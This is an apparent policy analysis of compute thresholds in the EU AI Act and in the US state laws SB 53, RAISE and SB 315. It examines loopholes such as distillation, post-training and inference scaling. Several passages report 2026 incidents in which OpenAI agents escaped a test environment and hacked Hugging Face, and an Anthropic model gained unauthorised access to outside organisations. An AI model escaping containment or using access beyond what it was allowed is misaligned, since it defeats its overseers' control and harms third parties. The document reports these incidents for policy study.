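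The exemption became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

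Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can go further. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews interviews with people on both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official said the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market.

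The Act gives some support to each side. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The notification rule fits this view, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model. But the Act explicitly exempts testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. One reading that reconciles the two views is that a company must manage a model's risks from the start of training if it intends to sell the model, but has no duties if it never sells it.

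On the official's reading, the Act would oddly become enforceable only after an escape, even though a developer needs to assess that risk beforehand. The Commission may make a broader argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies.

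If Scannell's reading is right, a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and test it for a year without being subject to any of the duties, while a competitor that released a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would normally have to meet them all.

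## Raising capability without raising counted training compute

Even a developer that releases its models can get more capability from them than their official training compute suggests. Partly for this reason, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted". She noted that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also warned that laws left easily exploited loopholes when they didn't specify exactly which operations count. She proposed a threshold that moves each year with the range of new models and applies to an index of several measures instead of compute alone. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research arm Hooker headed, added that developers might focus on staying below the threshold instead of reducing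 risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined many of the same techniques to find ways to fix thresholds. They estimated how much training compute each technique saves and asked how a law could add that amount back to a model's count. Developers already use most of these techniques to make models better or cheaper, so a capable model with a low compute count is weak evidence that its developer was trying to stay under a threshold.

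### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, has traditionally used most of the compute. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

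A law may not specify whether training done after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, counts toward its compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify this when it required American developers to report models above 10^26 operations, a requirement that ended in January 2025. The EU does count later training, but it counts an operation of fine-tuning the same as an operation of pre-training, even if the fine-tuning operation adds far more capability.

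Pistillo and Villalobos did not want the American order to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general. They used a scaling law in which loss falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15. Loss varies by about 1 per cent through chance, so they took a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest they could be confident was real. The compute needed for it, as a multiple of the original, is

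0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more. They rounded this up and proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several.

The 14.4 per cent figure comes from a calculation about pre-training, which nobody checked by fine-tuning models. It also depends heavily on the exponent, and rises to 50 per cent with the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. A more serious problem is that developers rarely fine-tune a model to lower its loss on general text. They want it to do particular things better, and that can take very little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the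 European Commission's research service, cites a small model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute.

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length, has produced larger gains. An article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, which scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, and o1, which scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used less than 10 per cent as much compute for the extra training as for the original. If so, the extra training would not have counted under the 15 per cent rule. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have counted, because it took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. It raised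 the model's score in a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

The 15 per cent rule was meant to detect developers that retrain a model and call it fine-tuning. It is a sensible way to do that, but it does not reliably show whether a model has gained a dangerous skill.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher gives a probability for every token that could come next, not just the one that did. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute.

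Small models are faster and cheaper to run, which gives developers a good commercial reason to distil them from larger "teacher" models. Meta, for example, used a large model called Behemoth to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family. But a law that counts only the compute used to train the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, even though the teacher largely determines what the small model can learn.

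Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can save up to a factor of ten in compute. Their evidence is mixed. Some of their examples compare model sizes rather than compute, and several involve language models from around 2020. In one set of experiments they plot, the best student models saved 60 per cent of the compute, a factor of 2.5.

### One student, three totals

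Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters, using Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters as the teacher. Meta trained the teacher with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the student on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The teacher also has to process those tokens to produce its probabilities. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as training the student.

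| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute, so this student falls below the EU's threshold. If the developer also sells the teacher in Europe, it must still meet the extra duties for that model. Pistillo and Villalobos worry more about an "incognito" teacher, which the developer never releases. Whether a developer can avoid the law this way depends on how closely regulators examine unreleased models.

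If the teacher's compute counted in full, even a tiny student that runs on a phone would exceed the threshold, and a developer with five students would count the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP five times. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to apply the duties to every student of a teacher above the threshold, but this would also cover the tiny student. The other is to make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would put the EU's at 10^24 FLOP. The student in the example exceeds that through its own training alone, but a phone-sized student with 2 billion parameters and the same data would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and stay below it. This second remedy is more proportionate, although the factor of ten is uncertain.

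Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate the teacher's probabilities, because the developer produces them for one particular student, but not the compute used to generate a dataset that other models could also learn from. A developer could have the teacher write ordinary text instead, which would reduce the student's total from 9.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of which compute counts will encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

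### Synthetic data and models that grade

Developers use synthetic data because good human writing is scarce and because a model can produce exactly the examples they need. Epoch AI estimates that generating such data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The American order did not count this compute, while the EU's guidelines count it if the data stay private. Microsoft generated the data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so to count the compute, it would have had to estimate how much another company's model had used.

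Models also help prepare training in ways that are harder to classify. They filter documents for quality and add worked steps to mathematics problems. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, models built practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often grades the main model's answers. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and the quality of its grades strongly affects what the main model learns. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train such auxiliary models from the main model's total. This is easier to administer, since one grader can serve many models, but it lets a developer improve a model by using a lot of compute to train its grader, without adding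 to the model's total.

### Reusing and expanding a model

A developer can also build a new model out of an old one. In model expansion, engineers copy a small model's trained parameters into part of a larger model. The larger model then learns faster than it would from scratch, which saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute in experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. The 76 per cent saving was for an image-recognition model, and the same study's best result for a language model was 60 per cent. In reinforcement learning, an old model can guide the early training of a new one, which can then surpass it. One model trained this way took about a tenth as many steps to match a model trained from scratch, and eventually beat that model's final score by 42 per cent.

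The evidence on expansion comes from research experiments, but developers would have a reason to use it even without any law, because it could halve the cost of training. The EU's cumulative total probably includes both the small model's training and the later expansion, but it does not adjust for the compute saved. If expansion saves half the compute, a model with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained without expansion using 1.8 × 10^25.

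Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the EU's threshold for expanded models, or cut it to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious. Better data and better algorithms also save compute, so it is hard to see why only expansion should get a correction. A regulator correcting for all of them would need a new estimate for each technique. It would be simpler to treat expansion as one more reason the threshold goes out of date, and to review the threshold for all models.

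Adding up compute can also overstate capability. Developers sometimes merge two separately trained models into one, which may double the counted compute without doubling capability. Erben and colleagues warn that a simple sum could discourage this useful technique.

### Inference at deployment and during training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it use more computation for each answer, known as inference compute. The model might reason for longer before replying, or produce a hundred attempts and have a program pick the best. Companies already sell this because customers pay for better answers. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's Act, the revoked American order and a non-statutory British code, and finds that none of them addresses inference compute.

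Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment, when people use the finished model, from inference during training, when the developer uses a model's long reasoning to help train a better one. For deployment, he gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

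If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute (four orders of magnitude more), the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model therefore performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is far above the EU's threshold, although its official total is only a tenth of that threshold.

Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference does not help, although developers were raising those plateaus quickly. The compute needed to serve many users is another limit. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A normal answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one 10,000 times as long takes about 2 × 10^18, still a tiny fraction of the training compute. Ten million of these longer answers would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the training compute. A company with many customers may therefore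 find it cheaper to train a stronger model, but someone with a single important question would not. This is a safety concern because a dangerous use may need only a few answers.

A threshold that included inference would have to depend on how people use a model, whereas current thresholds depend only on how the developer made it. Pistillo and Villalobos would nevertheless convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

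In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The paper proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget available for each request and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This avoids converting inference into training compute, but it works only if the developer controls the computers that run the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can set a larger budget. Tools complicate testing further because they can raise capability without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

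Inference during training is less of a problem for a threshold, provided that the law counts it. In training the Go program AlphaGo Zero, a search procedure ran a neural network thousands of times to find better moves than the network suggested on its own, and the network then learned to predict what the search had found. By repeating this cycle, the program far surpassed the best human players. Erben and colleagues report that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the compute, and Erben and colleagues would count the search as well.

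Ord thinks the same cycle might work for language models and would take them past the EU's threshold. But he reads the Act as imposing duties only from deployment, so a company could go through several rounds of improvement before anyone outside it knew.

### Proposed treaty limits

A treaty that bans training above a compute limit gives developers a stronger reason to look for substitutes for training compute than the EU's Act does, because the Act lets them accept extra duties and continue. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed such a treaty, to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and require approval and oversight for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the proposed maximum. *How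 to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty and verification proposals. Four of them limit training compute, and MIRI's is the strictest of the four.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined whether inference could undermine limits on training compute. The study, from a MIRI fellowship, combined public test results with estimates of training compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

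Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude. The exact rate is uncertain, because the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 is almost identical to Ord's rule of thumb, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7.

The disagreement with Ord is about how far inference can replace training. In every half-year of data, extra tokens helped less and less, and scores eventually levelled off. A model trained just below the proposed ban's compute limit could therefore match one trained with ten times the compute on some tests, but it is much less likely to match one trained with 1,000 times the compute.

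How much a model gains from extra inference also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from extra inference on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of AI agents.

These results are reassuring but tentative. Few models have public results at several inference budgets, most of the tests cover science and mathematics, and the compute figures for closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method used in the inference experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot. The amount of inference that models can use effectively has generally grown over time, so the plateaus may move.

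Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about inference during training. By one estimate, the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year, though the rate varies widely with the method of calculation. Developers also increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes each answer cheaper. Both trends make good training material cheaper to generate. Public data cannot show whether developers are already using AlphaGo Zero's cycle on language models, but the conditions for it exist. If a treaty did not count the compute used to generate training data, a developer could use far more than 10^24 FLOP for that purpose and still keep the training run below the banned level.

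### Seven accounting principles

Better accounting rules could close many of these gaps. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

| Principle | Effect on the gaps |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and technical costs of a project | Includes teachers, synthetic data, reward models and discarded training runs |
| Exclude free, open resources from others | Leaves the reuse of other developers' open models uncounted |
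| Exclude work that only reduces risks to society | Closes no gap, but avoids penalising safety work |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Makes it possible to count synthetic data from another company's model |
| Require itemised reports | Reveals unreleased teachers and doubtful exemptions |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Covers projects that save compute by buying expensive human-written data |
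| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Responds to more efficient fine-tuning, expansion and other new methods |

The principle of counting everything would make the most difference. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for training V3 left out the cost of R1, the stronger model that V3 learned from. In the earlier example, the student's full count would be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher were the developer's own unreleased model. But Llama 3 is free to download, so the exclusion for open resources would let a developer other than Meta leave out Llama 3's training compute and count only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This principle goes well beyond the Commission's guidelines, which exclude parent models and failed experiments. It would also be harder to apply, because a company's research often contributes to several models. Casper and colleagues accept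 that some cases will remain ambiguous.

The exclusion for open resources needs an exception, because otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer should still count anything it released itself in the six months before work on the new model began. The same exception would cover a company that published its synthetic data to keep it out of the EU's total.

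Casper and colleagues exclude safety work because counting it would discourage developers from doing it, which is also why the Commission excludes safety tests. They would also exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests. If a developer at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP had to count another 3 × 10^23 for such training, it could stay below the EU's threshold by leaving the model less safe. The exclusion could become a loophole, since some training may make a model both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues would therefore require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check.

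The seven principles apply only to a model's development, so they do not cover inference at deployment. They also depend on honest records, because regulators have no independent technical check for uncounted distillation or fine-tuning, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could also train large models on hardware spread across many sites, and that regulators should design registration rules to account for this.

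## The 10^26 threshold in US state law

Three American states have laws that set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. All three also add a revenue test so that the heaviest duties fall only on large companies. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI.

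### The two tests in SB 53

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose one, that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, before any release. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

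Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that pass both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out.

| Duty | Above 10^26 only | Above 10^26 and $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
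| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new frontier model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The duties apply to individual models, so a company with one model above the compute threshold does not have to report on its next model if that model falls below it.

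A company cannot get under SB 53's revenue threshold by splitting up, because the law counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control. The law also doesn't define control as a set percentage of shares, so an owner cannot stay just below a fixed figure. But the revenue test lags behind a company's growth. A laboratory that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 owes only the lighter duties until January 2028. The test also doesn't count money from investors. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, so a laboratory with $1 billion from investors and no sales could pay for several.

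The compute test has a gap when two companies train the same model. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and an unrelated company trains it further with 3 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither company has. A court could close the gap by counting the original run towards the second company's total, since the law includes that run in the model's compute. The same question would arise if the two companies were subsidiaries of one parent, because the law refers to affiliates only in the revenue test.

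### What legislators removed from the bill

Much of SB 53's narrowing happened in the last weeks before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) links the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

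Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They had added the lower figure only that summer, to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 2 per cent of what Heim and Koessler estimate a 10^26 training run costs.

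These amendments put some developers and models outside the law without any change to the product. A company with $300 million in revenue would have counted as a large developer under the earlier version but does not under the final law.

Legislators also removed a way to correct the threshold. The earlier bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, starting by 1 January 2027, but changing the number takes another act. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set a compute threshold for fine-tuned models. The European Commission has a similar power over the EU's threshold.

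The California Department of Technology must recommend definitions that track the frontier of AI, and must favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, so it is hard to replace even if it no longer tracks the frontier. It is hard for outsiders to verify, however. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

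### New York and Illinois

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use matching compute and revenue tests, and both take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The state laws differ in what they require above the threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California's deadline depends on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's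 legislators had cut a similar requirement.

A developer with customers in all three states can therefore plan around one threshold. That saves legal work, but it also makes the jump in duties at 10^26 larger, because a developer whose model crosses it takes on duties in three states at once. A capable model below 10^26 is not covered by any of the three laws.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

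In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The break-in resembled one of the risks in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

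"Reporting threshold" could refer to the model's compute or the seriousness of the incident. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, saying that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside regulation. He may be right, but he also said that Anthropic does not know how other developers train their models, and large laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret.

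The break-in happened during testing, but SB 53's incident rule isn't limited to released models. A developer must report any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, and the state's reporting form must have a place to indicate whether the incident arose from internal use. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, which has an exemption for research and testing that lawyers disagree about.

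The definition of an incident could have excluded the break-in whatever the models' compute. A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. To count as catastrophic, a single event must threaten to kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or to do over a billion dollars' worth of property damage.
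- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody as far as is publicly known, which rules out the first and third descriptions, and stolen access to a company's servers falls far short of the scale of harm in the second. Only the fourth requires no actual harm. The OpenAI models did bypass their developer's controls, but exploiting a weak point in a test environment is not necessarily deception. The fourth description also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to make a model escape from the test, so a lawyer could argue either side.

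The public evidence therefore rules out deployment status but does not show whether compute, the definition of an incident, or both were decisive. The definition is the better-supported explanation because anyone can check it against the text of the law, whereas checking the compute explanation requires a figure that OpenAI would have to disclose.

Lowering the threshold would bring the next such incident within the law's scope if the models used less than 10^26 operations. But if the incident did not meet the law's definition, the state could lower the threshold to 10^25 and still receive no report. The September 2025 amendments are relevant in both cases because they removed models below the compute threshold and some incidents without actual harm from the law's scope.

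All four of SB 53's descriptions of a critical safety incident refer to frontier models, directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations caused $2 billion in damage, its developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, although the law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models voluntarily.

Older laws apply regardless of a model's size. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A court can decide whether the access was unlawful without knowing how much compute was used to train the models, but only after somebody has discovered the break-in. SB 53 was supposed to get information to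 the state sooner.

### Anthropic's models below the threshold

McCandlish, who helped write the 2020 study of scaling laws that underlies much of the case for compute thresholds, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

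His total appears to follow SB 53's counting rule, at least for later training. He clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

McCandlish did not name the models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models still exceed 10^26 but several of its Opus models do not. He had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. If his new guess is right, that estimate was at least three times too high. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 also relies on outside estimates, so the true number may be lower.

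### Avoidance or obsolescence?

There are good reasons to think that Anthropic was not avoiding SB 53, even though a capable model just below a legal threshold looks suspicious. One is that some of its models used far less than 10^26 operations. A developer that only wanted to escape the law would stop at about 9 × 10^25, because cutting compute further would reduce capability with no additional legal benefit.

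Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping a model below the threshold. If Nesov is right that its largest models exceed it, the company already has to maintain a safety framework and would mainly save the work of reporting on one more model. SB 53 lets developers include that report in the system card, the technical document they often publish with a new model anyway. Complying costs little compared with training, and using less compute saves money whether or not a law applies.

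The timing fits ordinary technical progress. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that the 10^26 threshold could go out of date, since algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. About 14 months passed between Newsom's signature and McCandlish's statement. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law would have needed

10^26 ÷ 2^(14/16) ≈ 5.5 × 10^25

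by December 2026. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as other research suggests, the figure is 3.4 × 10^25. In either case a model that the law was meant to catch could have fallen well below the threshold without anybody trying to avoid it.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for a lower threshold is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A company gives up little by supporting a law publicly, and saying it needs less compute than its rivals makes it look good. The disclosure is better evidence, because McCandlish acknowledged that it would help competitors and because it draws attention to models the law doesn't cover.

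Obsolescence is therefore the much more likely explanation, but several kinds of evidence could change that. Planning documents might show that staff chose a compute budget with 10^26 in mind. If several companies disclosed exact totals and most fell between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, chance would be unlikely to explain the clustering. A company might also have moved compute into training teacher models or generating synthetic data since 2025. SB 53's counting rule mentions neither, so a project with a low official total could have used much more compute overall.

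Researchers could also compare how a company treats its models on either side of the threshold. If Anthropic publishes equally thorough risk assessments for models below 10^26, it is not using the threshold to escape that work. If the assessments become shorter just below the threshold, the company is taking advantage of it, even if it did not design the models to fall below it.

Guesses by Nesov, an outsider, suggest that the strongest models still need the most compute, even if the 10^26 threshold is out of date. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's recent improvements let it reach the same capability with about a third of the operations. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with the new methods would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successor.

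### California's plans

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Both Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, tied the request to the Hugging Face break-in. The request does not necessarily mean that OpenAI supports a lower compute threshold, since the state could also strengthen the law by widening the definition of an incident or adding duties for models already covered.

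*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on independent checks, auditors inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting. California published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations, which include mandatory standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

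None of the recommendations in the governor's announcement would change the 10^26 threshold, but some could make it less important. The announcement calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would include a start-up with five employees as well as OpenAI, so legislators would have to choose between very light standards and a new test of size or danger. Wider incident reporting would fix the Hugging Face problem if the definition of an incident caused it, but if the compute threshold caused it, the new reporting duty would also have to cover models below 10^26.

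*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a faster start needs a special route such as an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Without such a route, a new threshold passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028.

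### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10^25, IT之家 reports. A federal law with that threshold would also affect California's law, because the state's Department of Technology must align the definitions it recommends with federal ones where they suit SB 53's purposes. Congress is considering several AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation, according to Hashim and colleagues.

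David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden start-ups. The objection has some force because many start-ups can raise $7 million, Heim and Koessler's estimate of what a training run of that size cost in 2024. Kumar and Manning forecast that about three times as many models will exceed 10^25 as 10^26 at the end of 2026.

Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. If Congress combined it with California's revenue test, a start-up with $20 million in sales could train a model above 10^25 without taking on the heavier duties. A start-up controlled by a large company would still face them, because its parent's revenue would count. Start-ups would also face SB 53's lighter duties if Congress copied those and lowered their threshold too, since they have no revenue test. But a company that can spend $7 million on a training run can afford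 the lighter duties, which are mostly to publish basic facts about a model, report serious incidents and not lie about catastrophic risk.

A second reply is that Anthropic would bear much of the cost. McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most others because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between 10^25 and 10^26, though he cannot be sure without his competitors' figures. But a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a smaller rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic could still gain an advantage.

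Lowering the threshold would also work only temporarily. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about four and a half years. If it doubles every nine months, that takes two and a half years. Congress would have to revise the threshold about that often or delegate the task to an agency, which California's legislators declined to do.

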